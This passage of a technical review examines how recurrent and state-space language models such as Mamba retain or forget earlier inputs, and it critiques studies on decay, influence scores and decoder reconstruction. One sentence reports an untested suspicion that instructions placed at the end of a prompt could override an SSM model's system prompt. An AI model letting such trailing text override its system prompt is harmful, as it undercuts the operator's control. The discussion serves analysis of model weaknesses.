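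In a more controlled test, they trained small three-layer models to classify CIFAR-10 images, feeding in each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels with a class token at the end. They then replaced one row of the image (32 pixels) with random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 10. H3 is an SSM that predates Mamba, and RWKV is a linear attention model.

| Model | No noise | Last 32 pixels | 32 pixels in the middle | First 32 pixels |
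|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 12.6 | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 15.0 | 40.5 | 46.6 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 44.7 |

Mamba's accuracy more likely collapses under noise in the last row because the noise enters the state just before the model reads it out, and no model was trained with noise, than because the noise hides the object, since the bottom row of a picture rarely contains much of it. The middle column is more informative about memory. Those pixels lie about 500 steps before the end, and corrupting them still lowered Mamba's accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it clearly used them. H3 was far less sensitive to late noise than Mamba, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models to which the theorem applies.

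When a quarter or nearly half of the pixels were replaced with pixels from another class, the SSMs also adopted the new class much more often if the replaced part came last. Wang and colleagues suspect that instructions at the end of a prompt could override the system prompt of an SSM language model, and that fine-tuning may not help because the bias exists for all weights. They did not test this on a language model. The theorem doesn't support the point about fine-tuning either, since training can bring $A_{\max}$ arbitrarily close to 1.

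Wang and colleagues tested whether adding layers helps a model use more distant tokens. They trained Mamba language models with 16 to 72 layers and 140 to 550 million parameters. With a context of 2,048 tokens, models of the same size performed similarly at most depths. With 8,192 tokens, performance improved with depth, levelled off at around 32 to 48 layers, and then declined.

They attribute the reversal to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens grow more alike from layer to layer. Their second theorem says that the largest difference between two states of a layer is at most $1 - A_{\min}^{T-1}$ times the largest difference between the encoded inputs, where $A_{\min}$ is the smallest decay factor and $T$ is the length of the text. This bound hardly restricts the differences at realistic lengths. For $A_{\min}=0.9$ and $T = 2{,}048$, the factor differs from 1 by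 about $10^{-94}$. Their measurements support the explanation better. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, differences between tokens shrank in the deeper layers, and faster than in a transformer of the same size.

Their remedy, polarization, fixes one state coordinate's decay factor at 1, so that its contents never decay, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current token. They tested it on associative recall, where a model reads key-value pairs and must then give the value for each key shown. The table gives accuracy in percent for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

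| Fixed decay factors | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| One at 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| One at 0 | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| One at 0 | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

With two layers, the coordinate that never decays accounts for the whole gain. This is good evidence that decay was limiting recall, because the change affects little else. The other coordinate's role is less clear because the table has no four-layer model with only the factor of 1. A coordinate that never decays also has a drawback, since it adds up everything the layer writes to it and cannot clear old content.

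### Channels with short and long reach

Channels within a model differ in how far back they reach, which a single curve for the whole model does not show. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden attention of individual channels in Mamba-130M, which was trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens. They counted a token as within a channel's reach if its weight was above 0.001. Many channels, which they call local, reached only a short way back, while others, which they call global, covered all 2,000 tokens. On a text of 16,000 tokens, the global channels did not reach much further, so none of them reached the beginning of the text.

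Influence fades exponentially as the step sizes $\Delta_t$ add up. If they sum to 3 over 2,000 tokens, a coordinate with $A=-1$ keeps 5% of the first token's content. At the same average step size, the sum over 16,000 tokens is 24, and the coordinate keeps a fraction of about $4 \times 10^{-11}$.

LongMamba counteracts this without retraining. In the global channels, it skips every token whose step size is below a threshold:

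$$(\bar A_t, \bar B_t) \;\to\; (1, 0) \quad \text{if } \Delta_t < g .$$

A skipped token adds nothing to the state and causes no decay. Ye and colleagues use five sample texts to choose $g$ separately for each channel and text length, so that the total decay over a long text is about the same as over a training sequence.

LongMamba kept perplexity below 20 on books of up to 60,000 tokens, whereas the unmodified models exceeded 40 soon after 10,000 tokens. On LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-context tasks, it raised average accuracy from 8.4% to 17.3% for Mamba-1.4B and from 8.2% to 17.3% for Mamba2-1.3B. DeciMamba, an earlier method that drops tokens from all channels, reached 13.4% with Mamba-1.4B. The LongBench-E gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Ye and colleagues tuned two settings on the same benchmark.

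One of these settings is the boundary between local and global channels, which is oddly low for Mamba-1.4B. A channel counts as global if it keeps more than $10^{-30}$ of its initial state over the training length. That includes channels whose content shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 29 tokens, which are not global in the ordinary sense. For Mamba2-1.3B, the boundary is 5%, which corresponds to shrinking by a factor of $e$ about every 670 tokens.

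Given the improvement, these models probably fail on long texts partly because decay accumulates, not just because their states are too small. But skipping a token also keeps its information out of the state, which leaves less clutter there. Testing a version that stops the decay but still writes every token to the state would show how much each change contributes.

### The influence score

The decay factors say how long a token's trace lasts, but not how strong it was at the start or whether the output reflects it. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, combine all three in one score per token. They had first measured each input's effect on the final state of an image classifier, and found it concentrated in the corners of the picture, where the model's scanning paths start and end. Since the classifier averages the outputs at all positions, they switched to the effect on all outputs.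 For a single channel with one state coordinate, the score of token $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$I_k = \sum_{j=k}^{T} \big|\, C_j\, \bar A_j \cdots \bar A_{k+1}\, \bar B_k \,\big| ,$$

the sum of the absolute values in one column of the hidden attention matrix. A backward recurrence gives the scores of all tokens in a single pass. Let $P_k$ be the total effect on later outputs of one unit of state left after token $k$. Then $P_T = 0$ and

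$$P_k = \bar A_{k+1}\big(|C_{k+1}| + P_{k+1}\big), \qquad I_k = |\bar B_k|\,\big(|C_k| + P_k\big).$$

Here $\bar B_k$ determines how strongly the token affects the hidden state, the factors $\bar A$ determine how long that effect lasts, and the factors $C$ determine how much it shows in the output. If $\bar B$ and $C$ are always 1 and the text is long, the score is 10 for a decay factor of 0.9 and 2 for 0.5. Mabrok and Zafari's own formula omits one decay factor from the term for each later output, which gives 11 and 3 instead.

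Like other methods with frozen gates, the score leaves out a token's effect in erasing earlier content. It also misses cancellation between state coordinates, because the algorithm adds up their absolute values. Mabrok and Zafari nevertheless call the method faithful by construction. They tested it on images of mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, and the maps became more focused in deeper layers. However, they did not alter any part of an image to check whether high-scoring regions mattered more.

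#### The Gramian form

For a diagonal system with constant coefficients, *X-VMamba* also gives a closed formula. It squares the trace an input leaves and adds up the squares over all later steps:

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^{2k} B^2 = \frac{B^2}{1-A^2}.$$

In control theory, this is a diagonal entry of the controllability Gramian, which describes how easily inputs can move the state in each direction. For the two-coordinate network of the first section, where $B=1$, the formula gives 5.26 for the coordinate with $A=0.9$ and 1.33 for the one with $A=0.5$. The full Gramian is the matrix $GG^{\top}$ from that section for an infinitely long history. Mabrok and Zafari multiply each diagonal entry by $C^2$ and add the results. This ignores the off-diagonal entries, which are each 1.82 in the example. If the output is the first coordinate minus the second, their sum is 6.60, but including the off-diagonal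 entries gives the correct value of 2.96.

The more serious problem is that the coefficients of a selective model change at every token, while the formula treats a token's own coefficients as if they stayed the same for all later tokens. $\bar A_k$ acts on what was in the state before token $k$, and the trace of token $k$ depends on the decay factors of the tokens after it. Suppose a token has a decay factor of 0.9 and all later ones have 0.1. The formula gives 5.26, while the squares of the actual trace add up to 1.01. The backward recurrence doesn't have this problem, and Mabrok and Zafari used it in their experiments.

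### Influence scores of three language models

In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) applied the score to mamba-130m, mamba-2.8b and mamba-2.8b-slimpj. The last two are the same size, but mamba-2.8b-slimpj was trained on SlimPajama, a filtered collection of text. Mabrok and Zafari had each model continue short prompts by 20 to 40 tokens and averaged the scores over tokens and layers.

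The average was lowest for mamba-130m and highest for mamba-2.8b-slimpj in every category of prompt. For reasoning prompts, for example, the three models' averages were 127, 214 and 292. Scores in the last third of the layers were 11 times as high as in the first third for mamba-130m, and about 6 to 7 times as high for the larger models. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the average as a measure of capacity and propose that it grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, though three models of two sizes are too few to establish such a law.

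These comparisons also lack a common unit, as did the unscaled gains in Verwimp and colleagues' first results. Late layers may therefore score higher only because their numbers are on a larger scale.

As printed, the algorithm for language models also wrongly leaves out the step size, which Mamba multiplies by the input matrix before writing to the hidden state. A token with a step size of 0.001 writes a thousandth as much as one with a step size of 1, but the score treats them as equally strong. Mamba ignores a token mainly by giving it a small step size, so any comparison between kinds of words is doubtful.

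#### Position

Mabrok and Zafari report a strong recency bias because prompts with the important information at the end had higher average scores than prompts with it at the beginning (282 against 254 for mamba-2.8b-slimpj). But the scores are averaged over all tokens, and the prompts were worded differently, so the difference doesn't show that the last tokens had more influence.

Within a text, the pattern was reversed. The average score of generated tokens was only 0.75 to 0.97 times that of the prompt tokens before them. Mabrok and Zafari take this to mean that the prompt is the main driver of the output, but the difference could simply follow from the score's definition, since an earlier token's score sums over more later outputs. In a system that treats all tokens alike, with ten prompt tokens and thirty generated ones, the ratio is 0.73 for a constant decay factor of 0.9 and 0.97 for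 0.5, almost exactly the reported range.

#### Content words and function words

According to the paper's abstract, only mamba-2.8b-slimpj ranks content words such as nouns above function words such as "the", and this behaviour appears only at scale. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because Mamba-2.8b is just as large and lacks the behaviour. Size therefore isn't sufficient, even if it matters. The obvious difference between the two models is their training data, but with only one model per dataset, the behaviour could also come from chance variation in training.

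The results section contradicts the abstract. According to the results section, content words had higher scores in all three models, by 15 to 20% in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. If that is correct, the ranking already exists at 130 million parameters, and neither version supports the idea that it emerges with scale.

The claim about noisy prompts has the same weakness. Typos raised mamba-130m's average score by 6%, while various alterations lowered mamba-2.8b-slimpj's by 2 to 7%. Mabrok and Zafari interpret this as robustness that comes with scale, but they also report that the equally large mamba-2.8b reacted like the small model. They did not compare the models' answers with and without the noise, so it is unclear whether a lower score means greater robustness.

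### Many layers and added attention

The decay theorem applies to a layer and its own inputs. As in the two-layer example of the first section, a stack of layers adds routes by which an early token can reach the end. With two identical linear layers that each keep 90% of their state per step, an input from $n$ steps ago has the weight

$$(n+1)\, 0.9^{\,n}$$

in the upper state. This weight is 1 for the current input, rises to 3.9 for inputs from 8 or 9 steps ago, and falls below 1 only after 33 steps. With 24 such layers, the number in mamba-130m, the peak lies more than 200 steps back. Real models have connections that bypass layers, which would move the peak closer. Still, the example shows that exponential decay in every layer is compatible with a model that depends most on inputs from a good distance back.

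Adding layers doesn't entirely remove the decay. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by at most one more power of the distance, and the exponential decay eventually outweighs any such power. In a model of fixed depth, a token's influence therefore approaches zero with distance, provided the parts between the layers don't amplify small differences without limit. Depending on the weights and the text, the influence might become negligible after 500 tokens or after 500,000. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found scattered early tokens to be relevant in Mamba-130M, which suggests that a model can focus mostly on recent tokens and still use early ones.

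Attention layers compare positions directly, so a token can affect a much later output without passing through any of the decay factors in between. The theorem then limits only the routes through the recurrent layers, but these can still matter in practice. Ye and colleagues also tested Zamba2-1.2B, which combines Mamba layers with attention and was trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, its average accuracy was 7.0% at 16,000 tokens and 2.7% at 32,000. LongMamba raised these figures to 31.6% and 13.8%. On one task, finding a passkey in a long collection of essays, accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 0 to 73%. The attention layers had evidently not made up for what the recurrent layers lost, at least in this one small model and far beyond its training length.

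## Reconstructing past inputs from the state with a trained decoder

Decay factors and gradients measure how strongly an old token still affects the state, but not whether the token can still be identified from the state. In the tanh unit of the first section, the gradient vanishes, yet the sign of the state still shows whether the first input was 2 or −2. A direct way to find out what a state contains is to train a second model, a decoder, to reconstruct the earlier inputs from it and use the decoder's errors as a measure of forgetting. This avoids linear approximations, but the decoder can also fail to recover information that the state still contains.

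### Memory signatures

Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, train one decoder for each layer and each delay. For example, the decoder for layer 1 and delay 2 takes the first layer's cell state (or its hidden state, in a GRU) and predicts the character the network read two steps earlier. The recurrent network's weights stay fixed. The decoders are feedforward networks with ReLU units, generally with at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer. The memory signature is a table of their accuracies for every character and delay.

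In character-level language models trained on Shakespeare or the Wall Street Journal, accuracy fell steadily as the delay increased. Increasing the state from 80 to 640 units improved recall considerably and lowered perplexity by 15%.

How well a network retained a character had little to do with how well it predicted that character. A GRU trained on Shakespeare was poor at predicting "q" but retained it comparatively well, and the reverse was true of "y". Koppula and colleagues suggest that the network does not need a strong memory of "y". Spelling may also explain the difference, since a decoder can infer a "q" if the state still contains the letters "ueen" that followed it, whereas the letters after a "y" are much less help in identifying it. A decoder trained on the later characters alone would show how much of the recall comes from such inference, but the paper reports no such baseline.

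In four-layer language models, accuracy fell from the lowest layer to the highest. The upper layers either discard information about individual characters or store it in a form that is harder to decode. Doubling the depth of the decoders for the top two layers raised accuracy by less than 5%, which favours the first explanation, though a different kind of decoder might still do better.

A speech recogniser showed the opposite pattern. Its audio encoder is a stack of LSTM layers, and the characters were much easier to recover from the last layer than from the first. Koppula and colleagues think that deeper layers accumulate knowledge over a longer period. But because the input is sound, a decoder for the first layer has to recognise speech almost by itself, whereas the encoder has already done much of the recognition by the last layer. Low accuracy from the first layer therefore need not mean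 that it has lost information.

Signatures also change with the training data. An LSTM trained on Shakespeare had a perplexity of 6.79 on the newspaper text. Retraining it on 5% of that text lowered the perplexity to 4.11, compared with 3.44 for an LSTM trained on the newspaper from the start. The retrained network's signature also looked more like the newspaper model's. For example, both had similarly weak memory of "k" and "m".

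### Reconstructing whole texts from Mamba

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, reconstruct the entire input instead of one character at a time. A pretrained Mamba model reads a text, and its final state becomes the starting state of a decoder, which writes out the text token by token. The decoder starts as a copy of the same pretrained model, and only its weights change during training. They used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and texts of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length. They trained the decoders on the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile, the collection of texts on which Mamba was originally trained.

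Each layer's state has two parts, the recurrent state and a short buffer for the convolution. In the 130-million-parameter model, the recurrent states of all 24 layers contain about 590,000 numbers. The embeddings of 256 tokens contain about 197,000, so the limit from the first section, which arises when the inputs outnumber the coordinates, does not apply.

Two measures compare the reconstruction with the original. ROUGE F1 is a score for overlapping wording, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The omission rate of a token is

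$$1 - \frac{\text{occurrences in the reconstruction}}{\text{occurrences in the original}}.$$

For the smallest model, the ROUGE score on held-out text from the Pile was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on long texts. The table shows how the smallest model's score depends on the kind of text.

| Text | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
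| Web pages (Common Crawl) | | 69.7 |
| Mathematics exercises | 99.9 | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 99.7 | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 99.6 | 59.7 |
| Random numeric tokens | | 0.5 |

On newspaper text, numbers had the highest omission rate of all parts of speech, 50.8% for the 130-million-parameter model and 22.7% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When the decoder got a number wrong, the result was usually unrelated to the original, as when "42" became "57". The median wrong number differed from the original by two characters, and most originals were only two or three characters long. The decoder still put a number in the right place, either because the state still contained information that there had been one or because the decoder inferred it from the surrounding words.

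Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest. In both models, this rate was significantly higher than the rate for place names. Neither model's list of significant differences includes one between organisation names and words that are not names, so the result concerns only differences among kinds of names.

#### Early and late tokens

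Hossain and colleagues contradict themselves about how a token's position affects whether the model forgets it. In the main text, they report that the model forgets tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, which would fit the exponential decay that Wang and colleagues proved for single layers. But in the caption of the figure cited for this claim, they report more errors at later positions than at earlier ones.

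The caption could be right even if the state favours recent tokens. The decoder writes from left to right, so if it skips a word near the beginning, every later word ends up in the wrong place. A count of errors by position would then rise towards the end even if the state had retained the last words well. Until the contradiction is resolved, the study can't be used as evidence for a recency bias. The contradiction also weakens the study's defence of its method, since Hossain and colleagues argue that decoder errors can't matter much because their results reproduce earlier findings, including the recency bias.

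### Words that the decoder supplies itself

A decoder that has learned English can fill in words that the state has lost. Hossain and colleagues' decoder is particularly good at this because it starts as a complete language model and takes the words it has already written as input. Even with an empty state, it would produce many common words such as "the" and "of", and so would score well above zero on ordinary text.

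The omission rate has a similar weakness. If the counts are pooled across texts, a "the" that the decoder adds to one text cancels a "the" that it omits from another. Determiners such as "the" had the lowest omission rate, but a decoder that generated typical English without using the state would produce the same result.

Predictability may also explain several of the other results. Suppose a state retains 800 bits of information about a 256-token text. That is enough to recover the whole text if the decoder needs 3 bits per token beyond what it can predict by itself, but only 100 tokens if it needs 8, as it might for a list of numbers. In the second case, the state would appear to have lost most of the text, even though it holds as much information as in the first. In the smallest model, texts with higher perplexity did have higher omission rates. Hossain and colleagues conclude that Mamba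 stores unlikely text less well, but a state that stored likely and unlikely text equally well would also give this result.

They also suggest that Mamba forgets numbers because individual numbers are rare in its training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, compared with 30 times for each distinct noun and about 16,000 times for each determiner. But the tokens with the highest omission rates include "1", "3" and "4", which are surely not rare, though they are hard to predict from the surrounding words. Since the encoder and decoder start from the same pretrained weights, rarity could impair the decoder's ability to output numbers as much as the encoder's ability to store them.

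#### Subtracting what the decoder already knows

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, subtract the language model's own contribution. For each text, they optimise a single input vector until a frozen language model reproduces the text after reading it. They then measure how much the vector helps:

$$\text{information gain} = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}},$$

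where $H$ is the number of bits that the model needs to encode the text. A second measure, token gain, counts how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The information gain was nearly the same, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, so most of the difference in token count comes from the model's ability to predict English. Pythia models instead had a higher gain on random words than on books.

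The same subtraction would work for Mamba's states. Researchers could train a second decoder without any state, or give the existing decoder the state from a different text, and report only the improvement over that baseline in bits. Hossain and colleagues ran neither test. If the gap between mathematics and web pages remained under this measure, Mamba's state would contain less about mathematics; otherwise, the gap would reflect how predictable the two kinds of text are.

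Such baselines can change a conclusion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods in which one transformer uses another's internal activations to answer questions, such as which currency a country uses. On six sets of questions, a version trained for this purpose answered 64% correctly with Llama 3. The same model also reached 64% when it received only the original text and the question. When the two models knew different facts, the answers often came from the answering model's own knowledge. This research treats recovering the input text as a failure because the aim is to learn what the model has added to it. Studies of forgetting do aim to recover the text, but their decoders may also answer from their own knowledge.

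### Information that the decoder misses

The opposite error occurs when the state contains a token but the decoder fails to produce it. Hossain and colleagues' results on their shortest texts include errors that do not come from forgetting. In the standard implementation of Mamba, the convolution buffer of the lowest layer stores a projection of the last four tokens' embeddings, before any mixing between positions, so the state after a four-token text identifies every token. A perfect decoder would score 100 on these texts, so the missing 1.4 points must come from the decoder or the scoring. On longer texts, the buffer still gives the last four tokens an advantage, which decoding from the recurrent state alone would remove.

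The decoder showed a larger failure on texts made of a single token repeated 4 to 256 times. It nearly always produced the right token, but at every length above 4, it most often kept repeating the token until it reached the limit of 300. This error can't be due to the state, because each decoder had trained on texts of only one length and could have stopped at the right point without any information from the state.

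The score of 0.5 for random numbers is also too low to measure memory alone. It was meant to show how well Mamba retains numbers, and random numbers suit that purpose because they can't be predicted. But even if the vocabulary had 10,000 numeric tokens, which is probably far too many, a decoder that wrote 256 of them at random would match about 2.5% of the original by chance, five times the reported score. The score may be this low because the decoder failed on a kind of text missing from its training, or because the scoring joined neighbouring numbers into long strings that a single wrong digit spoils.

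Another sign that the decoders limit the results is that the model with 790 million parameters beat the one with 1.4 billion at 64 and 256 tokens, although its state is a quarter smaller. This could be a real difference between the encoders, but uneven training of the decoders would also explain it. Training decoders of several sizes for the same encoder would help distinguish these explanations, but Hossain and colleagues used only one size for each. They acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some of the omissions.

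Kuratov and colleagues optimised input vectors for Mamba models and found that a single vector was enough for a model with 1.4 billion parameters to reproduce 512 tokens. Since Mamba passes on information only through its state, the state after that vector must have contained everything the model needed to reproduce the text, apart from what it could predict from the preceding words. Hossain and colleagues found losses at half that length, but a lack of room in the state is unlikely to cause losses at 256 tokens in a model of this size. However, these vectors were found by optimisation, and a model processing ordinary text may store information in its state much less efficiently.

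Hossain and colleagues attribute the selective forgetting to Mamba's training on text rather than to its architecture. Separating the two would require training a decoder for an encoder with random weights and checking whether that encoder loses the same kinds of token. The study did not include this comparison.

### Identity, sensitivity and use

An input can be lost even when the state's gradient with respect to it stays large. For example, a state can add up its inputs, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, where each input is 0 or 1 and the state starts at 0. The derivative of the state with respect to every input is then 1 at any delay. But if the state is 5 after ten steps, no decoder can determine which five inputs were 1, because 252 different sequences lead to that state.

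Large language models may behave in a similar way. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that the first token's content had decayed by less than 1% after 8,000 tokens in three of the first eight heads (groups of channels) of one layer in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model. By then, each of these heads had added thousands of other tokens to the same state, so the first token may no longer be recognisable. Testing that would require a decoder.

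A state gradient also applies to only one text and one direction of change, whereas a decoder's accuracy is averaged over the test texts and may not hold for other kinds of text. A readout built from derivatives needs no training, so it adds no knowledge of the language, but it has the errors of the linear approximation.

A model may also not use information that a decoder can recover. *Present but Not Remembered* (2026) examines this in robot-control models that take camera images as input. In one of them, Octo-Small, a decoder recovered the previous image from the internal activations with a score of 0.389. Successive images are usually almost the same, so most of this score could come from the current image. Removing what the current image explains left at most 0.019 in any of 81 configurations. In layers after the fourth, a decoder could still recover the previous image, but that information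 no longer affected the robot's actions.

Both of the study's controls would apply to text, although its models are not recurrent language models and their images overlap far more than successive words do. The first control would remove what later words already reveal about an earlier one, much as the later letters of "queen" reveal the "q". The second would change the information in the state and measure whether the model's predictions change with it. Neither Koppula and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues ran these tests, so their results show what a decoder can extract from a state, but not what the model does with that information.

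## Tests with known answers and tests by editing the state

Two kinds of experiment test which inputs and which parts of the state a network relies on, and both do so more directly than a decoder. In one, researchers design a task so that they know which inputs decide the answer, then check whether an interpretation method finds those inputs. In the other, they edit the state and see whether the output changes as expected.

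### Informative steps at known positions

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, made sequences of 100 steps with 100 features per step, all random noise with a variance of 1. In one block of features and steps, they added 1 to every value for the first class and subtracted 1 for the second. Nothing else distinguishes the classes, so a map of the important inputs should highlight this block. They trained LSTMs to classify the sequences and computed each input's saliency $R_i$, the absolute value of the class score's gradient with respect to that input. To compare saliency with the input values $x_i$, they used the weighted Jaccard similarity,

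$$\frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)},$$

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. They also tested a modified LSTM with what they call input-cell attention.

| Steps with the block | LSTM, accuracy (%) | LSTM, overlap | Input-cell attention, accuracy (%) | Input-cell attention, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4 | 0.000 | 100.0 | 0.103 |
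| 30 to 70 | 98.6 | 0.000 | 100.0 | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100.0 | 0.019 | 100.0 | 0.110 |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that saliency in LSTMs vanishes over time. The early block is weak evidence for this, because the LSTM classified those sequences hardly better than chance and may not have used the block. The middle block is much better evidence. The LSTM classified almost all of these sequences correctly, so it must have kept the class in its state through the last 30 steps of noise, but its saliency missed the block completely. The tanh unit of the first section behaves the same way when it stores the sign of its first input.

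The overlap score also depends on the size of the gradients. A map with the right shape but a hundredth of the right size would score only 0.01. In another variant, the classifier used the average of the hidden states from all steps, which gives early inputs a short route to the output. Its accuracy on the early block was 99.9%, but its overlap was only 0.007, so distance is probably not the only cause of the low scores. The plotted maps are more convincing evidence that distance matters, since they show the plain LSTM's saliency concentrated in the last few steps.

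The paper also gives a theoretical argument. It reduces the recurrent Jacobian of an LSTM to

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

and multiplies these factors over all later steps. But content that stays in the cell passes only through the forget gates $f_t$. The output gate and the slope of the tanh affect it once, when the network reads it out. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a slope of 0.8, the formula leaves about $10^{-12}$ of the gradient after 30 steps, while the route through the cell leaves 0.30. Saliency can therefore vanish in an LSTM, but it doesn't have to.

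#### Input-cell attention

The modified LSTM receives weighted averages of all inputs so far instead of the current input alone. If $X_t$ has one row for each input up to step $t$, the network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t .$$

The weights in each row of $A_t$ add up to 1, and $M_t$ replaces $x_t$ in the LSTM's equations. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector. An early input can now enter the LSTM at the last step, so its gradient has a path that avoids the long product of recurrent Jacobians.

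This makes a new network easier to interpret, but it doesn't explain an existing LSTM. The new network must also keep every earlier input available, so it carries more than its state from one step to the next.

The most direct test of the plain LSTM used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Models trained only on the rest periods could not identify the task, so the useful information had to be in the task periods. Yet of the tenth of inputs with the highest saliency in the LSTM, more than 70% came from the rest periods. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs most salient in the input-cell attention network lowered it by 6%. The LSTM's own gradients were therefore a worse guide to the inputs it needed than the other network's gradients.

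### Arithmetic with known contributions

The synthetic sequences specify the positions of the important inputs but not how much each one contributes. Arras and colleagues designed a task that specifies both. Each step of a sequence has two coordinates. At two random steps, the first coordinate contains a number, $n_a$ or $n_b$, and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first is zero and the second contains a random number that the network should ignore.

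LSTMs with a single unit learned to output either $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$. The correct contributions are $n_a$ and $n_b$ for addition, and $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for subtraction. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

The table compares five methods. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. When a gate multiplies a signal, one version of relevance propagation (LRP) gives the gate none of the relevance and the other gives it half. A perfect method would put 100% of the relevance on the two relevant steps, and for subtraction its scores would have correlations of 1 with $n_a$ and −1 with $n_b$.

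| Method | Addition, relevance on the two steps (%) | Subtraction, relevance on the two steps (%) | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.68 | 98.3 | 0.979 | −0.988 |
| LRP, nothing to the gate | 99.95 | 99.3 | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| LRP, half to the gate | 54.09 | 42.3 | 0.077 | −0.289 |
| Occlusion | 99.82 | 25.4 | 0.990 | −0.690 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92 | 49.4 | −0.259 | −0.500 |

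Only the first two methods pass both tests. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails at subtraction because saturated gates make its approximation inaccurate. They attribute occlusion's failure to the training data, in which every sequence had two numbers, so the network is unreliable when one is missing. If so, occlusion correctly describes how removing a number changes this network's output. It fails the test because the reference answer is the formula the network was trained to learn, and the network follows that formula only on sequences like those in its training data.

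The reference answer also favours methods that give gates no credit. To subtract, the network must remember that one number has already arrived, so the first number also causes the second to count negatively. The formula $n_a - n_b$ gives the first number no credit for this effect.

Gradient times input has another advantage here because the output is linear in the two numbers. If a network has learned the formula, the gradient is 1 for $n_a$ and −1 for $n_b$, and multiplying by the inputs gives exactly the right contributions. Arras and colleagues therefore call the task a necessary but not a sufficient test.

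Their experiment on film reviews supports this caution. They removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell. On a scale where removing random words scores 0 and the best version of occlusion scores 100, the version of LRP that assigns no relevance to the gate scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition had failed at subtraction but was good at finding influential words. LRP also attributed negative ratings mostly to the negation in phrases like "not good", with an average relevance of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word.

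Later results suggest that success with a single unit doesn't fully carry over to larger networks. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the successful version of LRP does worse on the arithmetic task when the LSTM has more memory cells, and proposes changing either the LSTM's architecture or LRP's rule for products. Pitorro and Treviso's copying task similarly provides known answers for testing explanations of Mamba, since the source of every copied token is specified.

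### Reading a state as a list of words

To test a state by editing it, researchers need to know which direction in the state corresponds to which word. The Jacobian lens provides such directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced it for transformers. The lens starts from the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns this vector into scores for all tokens in the vocabulary.

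Let $r_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after some intermediate layer, and $z_u$ the residual stream after the last layer at position $u$. The lens is the average Jacobian

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial r_t}\right], \qquad u \ge t,$$

over positions and about a thousand texts. Multiplying a particular $r_t$ by $J$, rescaling the result and applying $W_U$ gives a ranking of the vocabulary. The top words are those that $r_t$ tends to make the model produce, now or later, across the texts used for the average. For each word, the corresponding row of $W_U J$ gives a direction in the residual stream.

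In September 2026, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to the hidden states of Mamba models. A state affects the outputs both through its own layer's current output and through the next state. Let $g_t$ be the derivative of the summed final vectors with respect to $h_t$, and $q_t$ the part that goes through the current output. Then

$$g_t = q_t + g_{t+1}\,\bar A_{t+1},$$

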